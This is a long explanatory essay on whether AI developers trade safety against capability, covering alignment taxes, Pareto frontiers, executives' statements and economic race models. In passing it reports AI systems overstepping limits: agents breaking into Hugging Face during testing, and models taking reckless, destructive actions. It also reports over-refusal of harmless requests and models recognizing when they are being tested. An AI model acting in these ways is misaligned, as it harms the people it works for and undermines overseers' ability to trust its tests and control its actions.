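# When AI developers deny tradeoffs between safety and capability, what gets hidden

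## What it means to trade safety against capability

AI companies pursue both capability and safety. Capability is how well an AI system can do tasks, whether or not it should do them. Safety is how well a system and the company running it avoid causing serious harm through misuse, error or the system's own aims. A developer faces a tradeoff between the two when it can have more of one only by accepting less of the other. People disagree about whether developers face such tradeoffs and how openly they should discuss them, and developers have given different answers at different times.

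Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, makes one of the plainest claims that safety and capability go together. Its website says that it approaches "safety and capabilities in tandem" and plans to improve capabilities as fast as possible, provided "our safety always remains ahead." Fortune (2025) quoted the same words in February, when the company had no product ready for market.

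The statement could mean that the same researchers work on both problems, or that a technique which improves one never harms the other. It also implies that if safety ever fell behind, the company would have to hold capability back to keep its word, which is a tradeoff. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared building AI and making it safe to building airplanes and preventing them from crashing, and called the idea superficially plausible. The comparison works well for the design of a wing but less well for the timetable, because an aircraft can't carry passengers while it is being inspected. So when a company denies a conflict, it matters which part of the business it means.

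### How a company makes and releases a model

To build a large language model, a developer first pretrains a neural network to predict enormous quantities of text until it picks up general abilities. The pretrained model is awkward to use because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so the developer trains it further. Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, listed the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Staff collect prompts and model answers, and train the network to imitate the answers. They then collect people's comparisons between rival answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the first. Human evaluators check the result. Safety training is the part of this work that gets the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. It uses much the same methods as the training that makes the model helpful,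 which is one reason the two are hard to separate in a company's accounts.

Developers then test the model. Before Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it ran internal safety evaluations and had both its own staff and outsiders attack the model to find weaknesses (a practice called red-teaming), according to a company executive in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Developers usually publish their test results and safeguards in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Many also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

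Models released to the public come with safeguards. Fable 5 routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic sells the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a narrower set of customers. Testing also doesn't catch every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw while using a long-running model internally and that existing tests had missed. The company suspended access and built new tests.

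### Four places where a tradeoff can arise

An alignment tax, sometimes called a safety tax, is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Leike divided it into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already made a similar division in describing how AI systems compete, distinguishing how well a system performs, what it costs and how soon it can exist. Together they suggest three places to look for a tradeoff, and competition between companies adds a fourth.

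Safety training may leave a model worse at some task than it would otherwise have been. Leike proposed measuring this loss, known as the alignment tax, by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the original, the tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative. OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, to models of similar size without that training, though Leike noted that this comparison left out content restrictions. Those restrictions can make a model less useful when the model or a filter declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is known as over-refusal.

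Safety experiments compete with training the next model for a developer's budget of chips and engineers' time. Leike's admittedly rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Some of that spending served both goals, because it made the model more useful as well as better behaved. The conflict is sharpest for work that customers will never notice, such as looking for hidden aims in a model that already sells.

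Safety work takes time, and a finished model earns nothing while it is being tested. Leike said that the first round of further training on GPT-3 took about nine months, and that later rounds took about three because the team could reuse data and code. He warned against extrapolating from that, since at some point the old methods stop working on more capable models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months.

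A company that accepts any of these taxes may lose ground to a rival that does not. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch to another. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. But Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, described how Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win business customers.

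Unlike the other three tradeoffs, the tradeoff between rivals depends on what everyone else does. If all developers delayed their models by the same three months, none would lose its place, but each would still have waited three months. Amodei used this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he argued that coordinated slowing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He also called for slower improvement in capabilities. His proposal was meant to remove the tradeoff between rivals while accepting the one in time.

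A developer can therefore be right that one decision involved no tradeoff and wrong about another. OpenAI reported that a new training method had made its GPT-5 Thinking model "both safer and more helpful" than o3, an earlier model. The method trains a model to give the most helpful answer it safely can, whereas older training pushed it to either comply or refuse. Even if the reported result is exactly right, it doesn't show how many researchers OpenAI assigned to safety that year, or whether the company had wanted another month of testing.

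Companies can also move a tradeoff from one place to another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, the company said the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic avoided a longer delay by giving some users a weaker answer, and it was open about this, although "safely and quickly" sounds like a denial of any conflict when read alone.

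### The Pareto frontier

Developers often support the claim that safety and capability go together by pointing to a new model that beats its predecessor on both. To see how much such a comparison can prove, suppose a developer can train its next model at any of three settings, and scores each resulting model out of 100 for capability and for safety.

| Setting | Ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
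| B | 82 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 50 |

Moving from A to B improves both scores, so anyone who cares only about safety and ability has no reason to stay at A. Moving from B to C adds 8 points of ability but loses 20 points of safety. B and C, but not A, are on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of options where one score can't improve unless the other gets worse.

A developer that starts at A can truthfully say that it can improve both safety and capability. The broader claim that there is no tradeoff is false here, because a developer that has reached B still has to decide whether C's extra ability is worth the loss of safety. Checking that claim requires knowing about C, the model the company could have built but didn't, and outsiders usually see only the old model and the new one. For example, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3 is good evidence of a move like the one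 from A to B, but it doesn't show what else was available.

A reasonable reply is that frontiers move. A new training method might add a setting D, with ability 91 and safety 72, that beats both B and C. If such methods arrive often enough, the choice between B and C may matter less than the search for D, and a company that talks mostly about the search is not being evasive. But the search takes staff and computing power, so part of the tradeoff becomes a choice about how to spend the budget. And higher scores on both ability and safety may still fall short of what is needed. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers the view that more capable models have also become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes their abilities create.

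Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derived a formula for such a frontier inside a single model. The theory assumes that a network represents safety as one direction in the space of its internal activity and a given ability as another. Training can shift that activity only by a limited amount, B, because developers penalize changes that take the model too far from where it started. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest possible safety gain ΔS for a given change in ability ΔC is:

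ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B is 10. At an angle of 90 degrees, the two directions are independent, and training can add 10 units of safety without changing ability. If the developer also wants 6 units of ability, it can add at most 8 units of safety, because both gains draw on the same limited amount of change. At 60 degrees, the directions partly agree. Training can then add about 8.7 units of safety if ability stays the same, and the full 10 if ability rises by 5. This is a negative tax, like the move from A to B. Raising ability by more than 5 reduces the safety gain again. Each unit of safety takes away a full unit of ability only when the directions are exactly opposite, at 180 degrees.

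Young calls an angle of zero an unavoidable tradeoff, which is confusing because at that angle the formula has safety and ability rising together one for one. The developer just cannot change one there while holding the other still. The theory also predicts that part of the tax shrinks in larger models, which have more room to keep unrelated features apart, while another part, set by the structure of the data, remains. All of this depends on the assumption about directions, and Young describes the theory as consistent with earlier experiments but does not count them as evidence for it. The formula doesn't measure the effects of safety training, but it does show that the same model can allow both joint gains in safety and ability and a real tradeoff between them, depending on where the developer starts and how far it pushes.

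### Denial, silence and undisclosed decisions

Suppose the developer at setting A picks B and tells the public that safety and capability never conflict. This denial is false because the company gave up 8 points of ability that C would have provided. It also hides a choice in favor of safety that the company might have been proud of. The company could have said the same thing after picking C, a choice against safety, so outsiders can't tell from the statement alone which choice it made.

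Suppose instead that the company publishes its ability score and never mentions how ability relates to safety. By staying silent, the company makes no false claim, but outsiders can't tell what has happened inside it. Perhaps nobody there has compared B with C. Or perhaps the executives agreed never to release a model scoring below 65 on safety, without disclosing the rule publicly. This would be an undisclosed decision, because staff act on the company's priority but customers, investors and regulators don't know what it is. A company can have an undisclosed decision whether it denies the tradeoff or stays silent about it. Finding out whether one exists generally requires budgets, internal rules or an account from someone who was there.

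Some testimony suggests that companies weigh the question in private. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees of AI companies. He described to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, a "continuous process of conflicted feelings and internal discussion" about whether to stop. This is one critic's impression, and unease among employees does not show that executives have settled how to rank safety against capability.

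A company can admit that a tradeoff exists without disclosing how it has decided it. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summarized their position as safety over growth "even at a cost", but noted that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledged "a real tension" between leading the field, which gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' practices, and speeding the whole field up. He added that the company had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In his September essay he had written that Anthropic always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicizing AI's risks. He gave no figure, so the fraction could be a tenth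 or a half.

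## The view that safety and capability advance together

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay on the company's website setting out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wrote that OpenAI often had to make progress on safety and capability together, that it was "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately," and that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In the next sentence he added that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" needed to increase.

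Calculating a ratio requires measuring its two parts separately. Suppose OpenAI's existing projects will add 10 units of safety and 20 units of capability this year, a ratio of 0.5. The company then adopts a new training method that adds 5 more units of safety and 15 more of capability. The totals become 15 and 35, and the ratio falls to about 0.43, even though the method improved both. To raise the ratio, OpenAI would have to favor methods that add relatively more safety, move staff to safety work, or slow its work on capability. Altman's two claims are compatible if the first describes how researchers work and the second describes what they need to achieve, but not if "false dichotomy" means that the goals never conflict.

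Altman's draft did not contain the sentence about the ratio. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, read the draft and later published his comments. He agreed that safety and capability are often connected, but objected that capability is usually far ahead of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended. He wrote that if progress on capability stopped that day, researchers would still need many years to catch up, for instance in learning to see what happens inside a model. He expected human extinction if developers kept the current ratio or improved it only slightly. The published essay includes the sentence about the ratio but doesn't specify how much the ratio must increase, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 would satisfy it. Overall, Soares had the impression that Altman had changed the wording to accommodate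 other people's views without changing his own mind on the main disagreements.

### Company statements in 2025 and 2026

Since then, leading developers have sometimes denied that safety and capability conflict, sometimes ranked one above the other, and sometimes admitted a conflict. Often a single executive has taken more than one of these positions within a few months.

Developers who deny the tradeoff tend to deny it for only one part of their business. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", reasoning that AI improves in steps and that people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It also hoped to learn how to optimize safety and capability "under a unified objective." But it wrote in the same document that its safety framework guides "hard tradeoffs", so its denial applies only to releasing models.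 Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever and two partners launched in June 2024 with safe superintelligence as its "sole focus" (Fortune, 2024), goes further. The company says that it works on safety and capability "in tandem" and that its business model protects both from short-term commercial pressure, which would remove much of the tradeoff that competition creates.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, put avoiding harm first and accelerating second, adding that "the order is key." He also acknowledged "real trade-offs." In an interview for Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), he said developers would have to give up some capability to keep humans in control, though he also spoke of finding ways to achieve both at once.

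Altman ranked safety above momentum in August 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed a similar ranking in September, when Amodei called for a slower pace. Berkowitz reported that Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Neither said in those posts what his own company would give up. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz's account of the day includes no statement from Meta.

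Amodei has both denied and admitted a conflict. In December 2025 he told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses wanted. Two months later he said on a podcast that the company was under great commercial pressure and that its "safety stuff" made things "even harder", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. Both statements may be true, because safety work could attract customers and still cost more than it brings in. But someone who heard only the first would not have learned about the cost.

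Altman has gone from describing the tradeoff as a future possibility to describing it as a present one. In April, he wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience," meaning that people would be able to do less with AI so that society could better withstand its risks. By September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, he told Axios (2026) that "from here on" progress on safety would probably set OpenAI's pace. He and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed an international body that could slow development so that safety could keep up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In October he again acknowledged a tradeoff, but this time he defended the other side of it, saying that AI's benefits justify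 accepting some harm, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026).

Four separate arguments support the claim that safety and capability advance together. Each removes or reduces only some of the tradeoffs in performance, budget, time and competition.

### Safety research needs strong models

Amodei has called the dangers of AI "an empirical question" and said that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. Researchers can't study how a model hides its aims until some model is able to hide them. Anthropic's early experience supports his view. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) quotes the company's 2022 finding that training models to be helpful and harmless reduced the abilities of small models but improved those of large ones. A laboratory with only small models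 would have wrongly concluded that this training makes large models less capable too.

On this view, the budget tradeoff is smaller, because the computing power used to train a strong model also produces what safety researchers need to study. The researchers still need chips and staff for their experiments, and the argument does not show how fast anyone should build the next model. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), pointed out that a developer who wanted to learn from each system would release one, then wait to release another until researchers had learned what they could and society had adapted. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alignment researchers told Alexander that they already had all the work they could handle with existing models.

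Faster progress also leaves less time before the dangerous systems arrive. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that they had overreacted, but his point was that the date had moved closer.

Alexander also set out a defense of speed that he did not accept. If developers discover the most efficient training methods early, further progress will be limited by the supply of chips, which companies can increase only slowly and in plain view. If developers hold back, an AI somewhat smarter than people might later find those methods itself and improve very quickly. Moving fast now would then leave more time later, when the models are most worth studying. The defense depends on a guess about what will limit future progress. Even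 if the guess is right, developers are giving up time now to gain time later. Altman also conceded the value of time in his 2023 essay. He thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models.

### A model that follows instructions is more useful

A language model that ignores its instructions is unsafe and of little use. *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on this overlap between safety and usefulness. Its main example is training on human feedback, which made models less toxic and much better at conversation and other tasks. Other examples include rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer, which the essay credits with improving the ability and safety of OpenAI's o1 models.

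The ideal would be a technique that eliminated the risk of human extinction and improved capability so much that no developer could compete without it. Even companies indifferent to safety would adopt it. Such a technique would remove both the performance tradeoff and the tradeoff between rivals, which is why the essay argues that a negative tax is better than a tax of zero. No known technique comes close, and the essay calls the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic." It also says that developers would still face choices between performance and alignment after a technique had improved the options for both. In the earlier example, finding setting D doesn't rule out a setting E that is more capable and less safe than D.

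A survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers partly prompted the essay. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than they were, and about 65 percent disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. But someone can disagree with that and still think the two often compete for the same chips.

The essay notes that GPT-4 is far more useful than GPT-4-base, the same model before its further training. Readers objected that this comparison omits a third option, which is to train a model just as carefully to be helpful but leave out the refusals. One commenter doubted that leaving them out would reduce the model's capability, and thought it might increase it. Human feedback as a whole could then increase capability while the part that teaches harmlessness reduces it. The essay's defenders replied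 that human feedback inherently improves both safety and capability, and that the gains go far beyond whether a model will use rude words. That is a fair answer about the technique, but it doesn't separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of the other training.

Another commenter argued that alignment work carries a tax, even when it improves the model, if the company could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. A third pointed out that alignment research can produce useful by-products without making a safe powerful AI any easier to build than a dangerous one.

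Safety and usefulness have risen together in recent models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took fewer reckless and destructive actions than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and also refused fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that a model can become safer without becoming more annoying. The company also noted some worrying hints of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, which makes good test results harder to trust.

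Better behavior also doesn't guarantee lower risk. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released and also as the one that probably posed the "greatest alignment-related risk". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts the company's comparison of the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails. So even when obedience and usefulness overlap enough to remove much of the performance tradeoff, a developer may still wonder whether it should have waited before releasing the model.

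### Customers pay for reliability

Businesses don't want software that invents facts or leaks their secrets. Kahn reported that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company toward Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. According to data that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in 2025, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from businesses that build products on its models, slightly more than the $2.9 billion earned by the much larger OpenAI. If safety attracts customers, a cautious company need not fall behind a careless one, and competition creates less of a tradeoff.

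Those sales reflect more than the value of safety. Kahn attributed Claude's success largely to its better performance at tasks businesses care about, particularly coding. Customers also use "reliability" to mean something narrower than safety. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, summed up their question as whether the model does what they asked. A model that never refuses anyone would easily pass that test. A business has more reason to pay for protection against failures that would hurt it than for precautions against another customer's misuse.

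Albergotti suggested that Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability. He also thought that today's models are powerful partly because they are unpredictable. If he is right, the demand for reliability gives companies a commercial reason to accept lower performance, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff. Amodei's complaint about commercial pressure also suggests a tradeoff, since safety work that fully paid for itself would not have made the pressure worse.

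In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings reassure engineers, investors and corporate buyers while making the general public more afraid of AI. Airlines learned to keep safety out of their advertising. By the 1930s their advertisements avoided mountains, night flights and maintenance work, and after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 the industry stopped using the word "safe" in its marketing, according to a security expert Gioino cites. Airlines still give safety briefings on every flight because the law requires them to. Amodei instead attributes the public's distrust to the AI industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. In either case, the airline example weakens the link between safety and sales.

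### A careful company needs to stay at the frontier

Anthropic also argues that it can improve the whole industry by competing in it. Amodei told Time that the company could start a "race to the top" on safety, in which rivals copy one another's precautions. According to Fortune (2025), he has pointed out that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, its version of a safety framework, and that it shares its safety research openly. For this to work, the company has to remain important enough to copy. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

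Under this argument, rivals force a tradeoff on a careful company. Anthropic builds more capable models sooner than it might otherwise like, and in return expects influence over how everyone builds them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much influence Anthropic gains and how it uses that influence.

In September 2026, three rival leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours, which is some evidence that the influence is real. They would have been unlikely to do this for the head of a minor laboratory. But they had other reasons to agree. Berkowitz noted that politicians were threatening a crackdown, and that publicly committing to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid one on terms set by others. Altman had also told Axios ten days earlier that safety would determine how fast OpenAI moved.

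Alexander doubted that a company could hold a lead long enough to use it. He wrote in 2023 that DeepMind had expected to stay ahead but OpenAI had caught up, and that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had then matched OpenAI's language models within months. In his view, each attempt to get ahead had only moved everyone forward. The plan also requires companies to give up profitable releases once the stakes are high enough, after years of racing each other. Anthropic's 2026 decision to withdraw a promise to pause makes it harder to trust that they would.

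In his September essay, Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing by more would let those projects overtake them. On this reasoning, a lead is time that a company can use for safety, and a six-month lead allows at most six months of delay. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulation in their own favor or a political stunt.

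## The view that they conflict and companies should say so

A company that took up Sacks's dare would give up time, revenue or its lead. People who believe that safety and capability conflict want companies to say so, because nobody can plan for a tradeoff that developers deny. They argue that requiring a system to be safe rules out others that would perform better, and that safety research takes chips and staff that could be used to build the next model. They also argue that a company that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

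### Safety as a constraint

A short online essay, *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, argues that for almost any goal, and almost any AI agent that achieves it safely, some other agent would achieve more of it unsafely. For example, a trading program that obeys the law might earn less than one that steals.

Part of this is a matter of logic. Let A be the set of all systems a developer could build, S the set of those that are safe, and c(a) the capability of system a. Every system in S is also in A, so:

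max {c(a) : a in S} ≤ max {c(a) : a in A}

The best safe system can't be more capable than the best system of any kind. The gap in capability between them is the alignment tax for an ideal optimizer, meaning a developer that always finds the best system available. This tax is never negative, but it can be zero, because the most capable system may happen to be safe. For example, no unsafe calculator can add better than a safe one that always adds correctly.

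The essay claimed that an unsafe system would nearly always do better than a safe one, which is more than the inequality proves. The author thought that precise definitions would make this true but did not work them out. When a reader mentioned the alignment tax, the author replied that people already found the idea of a tradeoff plausible, and that the essay's contribution was to urge them to act on it. Acting on it meant studying when AI experiments become unsafe and convincing the few people who lead the field that the tradeoff exists.

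Real developers don't optimize perfectly, so safety work can make their models more capable. In the earlier example of three settings, a developer at A that refuses to release any model scoring below 65 on safety has to move to B. It gains 2 points of capability over A but gives up the 8 points that C would have added. One person can truthfully report a gain by comparing B with A, while another truthfully reports a loss by comparing B with C.

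Training on human feedback gave developers a gain of this kind. But once researchers publish such a method, a developer with no interest in safety can use it too. Because the gain came from discovering the method, a company can keep it without following the rule.

The inequality also assumes that the developer wants as much capability as possible. If a company instead wants profit, and loses money whenever its model harms a customer, its most profitable model may be a safe one. This reasoning underlies the claim that customers pay for reliability, but it holds only to the extent that the company itself pays for the harm.

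### Scarce chips and hours

An hour that an engineer spends looking for hidden aims in a finished model is an hour that nobody spends on the next one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expressed the same point about computing power as an equation:

i + x + s = 1

Here i is the share of a company's computing power that serves customers, x is the share for capability research, and s is the share for safety research. Gan, an economist, assumes for illustration that a company working at full speed puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, which leaves 45 percent for customers.

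Under the equation, more safety research must mean less of something else, but not necessarily less capability research. The company could double its safety share to 10 percent by cutting the share for serving customers from 45 percent to 40. It would then lose revenue, which might leave it with less to spend on chips the following year.

How much a company gives up also depends on what the extra computing power achieves. In Gan's model, half of the normal progress on safety needs no dedicated computing power, which allows for some of the overlap that companies describe. The other half has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast. Capability research has diminishing returns too. If the model's assumptions are roughly right, a company could halve capability research's share of computing power and delay the most advanced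 system by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22, partly because the company's stock of chips doubles every six months.

But four months may be enough to lose a race. Spending more on safety may also fail to prevent a disaster. In September, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced that investing in risk prevention would not be enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly. Gan's model gives the same result. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 54 percent if three competing companies each put a quarter of their computing power into safety, and to about 4 percent if they agree on the pace that suits them best as a group.

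### The race between companies

Gan's three companies are racing through what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The company that finishes first has the best chance of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three. Each company therefore keeps the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates. The companies finish in 18 months when they race and would take 69 months under a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds everyone.

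The model doesn't prove that companies race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, and then set the strength of competition so that companies would choose that speed. The common rule is also far stricter than "slower" suggests. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a 69-month takeoff leaves capability research with less than 0.1 percent of computing power. Delay reduces the risk only because researchers keep learning about safety. If they learned nothing, a slower pace could increase the danger, since people would spend more months alongside hazardous systems.

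Self-interested companies might also slow down without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, even firms that care only about money pace themselves. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their newest models, because a rival can build a large lead before anyone responds. The firms also ignore harm to everyone else, so a risk low enough for them to race may still be much too high for the public.

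Two chief executives have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts the exchange and models firms that suspect a rival might never stop. In the model, both firms keep going until disaster strikes if trust is low, but will probably stop if it is high. Detecting a rival's decision faster can make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

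Companies have a practical reason to admit the tradeoff between safety and capability. A company that denies it gives its rivals little reason to believe it would ever hold back. It also weakens the case for a common rule, because nobody would need one if the safest pace were also the most profitable.

### Carlsmith and Kokotajlo on holding back

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, examines what a slowdown would require and what its downsides would be. By "capability restraint" he means the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. His basic argument is that safety research takes time, and that AI systems, which may eventually do most of it, will need time too.

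Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. He imagines that your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent. If the rival does, the risk is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent.

Suppose your country values its own victory at 100, a rival's victory at 50, a shared outcome at 75 and extinction at zero, and that it would win by rushing. Rushing is worth 50 to your country whatever the rival does. Holding back is worth 20 if the rival rushes and 67.5 if the rival also holds back. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. But if your country disliked sharing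 power so much that it valued the shared outcome at only 50, holding back would be worth 45 even if the rival held back too, so your country would rush in either case. Carlsmith acknowledges that some leaders may have such values, or may not believe in the risk at all, but he argues that assuming the other side will race can itself cause the race.

A single company can hold back in two ways. If it has a lead, it can slow down until its rivals catch up. Or it can drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research, though the remaining companies would pose the same dangers as before. Carlsmith therefore puts more hope in rules that cover everyone. He is relatively optimistic about domestic regulation that would require a company to satisfy a neutral third party before taking a dangerous step, and much less optimistic about agreements between rival countries.

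He also acknowledges that a delay would postpone whatever good safe superintelligence would do, including for the roughly 60 million people who die each year. He puts an average person's risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year and the risk of some other catastrophe ending civilization at about 0.1 percent. He calculates that even if superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of delay to meet that standard easily, but several decades might not.

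A long pause would also be hard to maintain. According to one estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. He also worries that enforcing restraint would concentrate power or let authoritarian countries catch up. He thinks people who favor slowing down should acknowledge these tradeoffs too.

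Kokotajlo takes a harder line, telling Mills that he doesn't believe developers can safely scale AI and that people who work on scaling "are doing something wrong." He wants the top companies to stop using their computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. In the terms of the constraint argument, he thinks no safe system could be much more capable than those that exist now, so no amount of safety spending would make the next step acceptable. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people could find a way to scale safely through willpower. Both are stating beliefs about unfinished research. Carlsmith thinks even people who expect technical safety work to be difficult shouldn't give up on it.

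### The case that company language matters little

Skeptics argue that AI companies are ordinary businesses, and that what they say about safety will not change what they do. Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they could justify only by releasing ever better models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow, and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf did not want the industry to police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

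Events that month gave the skeptics some support. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Anthropic's greater emphasis on safety had evidently not reassured him. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan points out that the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit.

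The skeptics could be right about motives and still be wrong that language has no effect. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about profit, yet their beliefs about each other determine whether they stop. Language can also affect people outside the industry. Karpf agreed with Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and used it to argue for outside regulation.

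But a company can easily praise restraint without practicing it, and one that intends to race has a good reason to do so, because its rivals might believe it and slow down. The skeptics' case therefore weakens only the hope that an admission will do much by itself, not the constraint, scarcity and race arguments. To be believed, a company would need to commit to something others can check, such as a budget or a rule about when it will stop.

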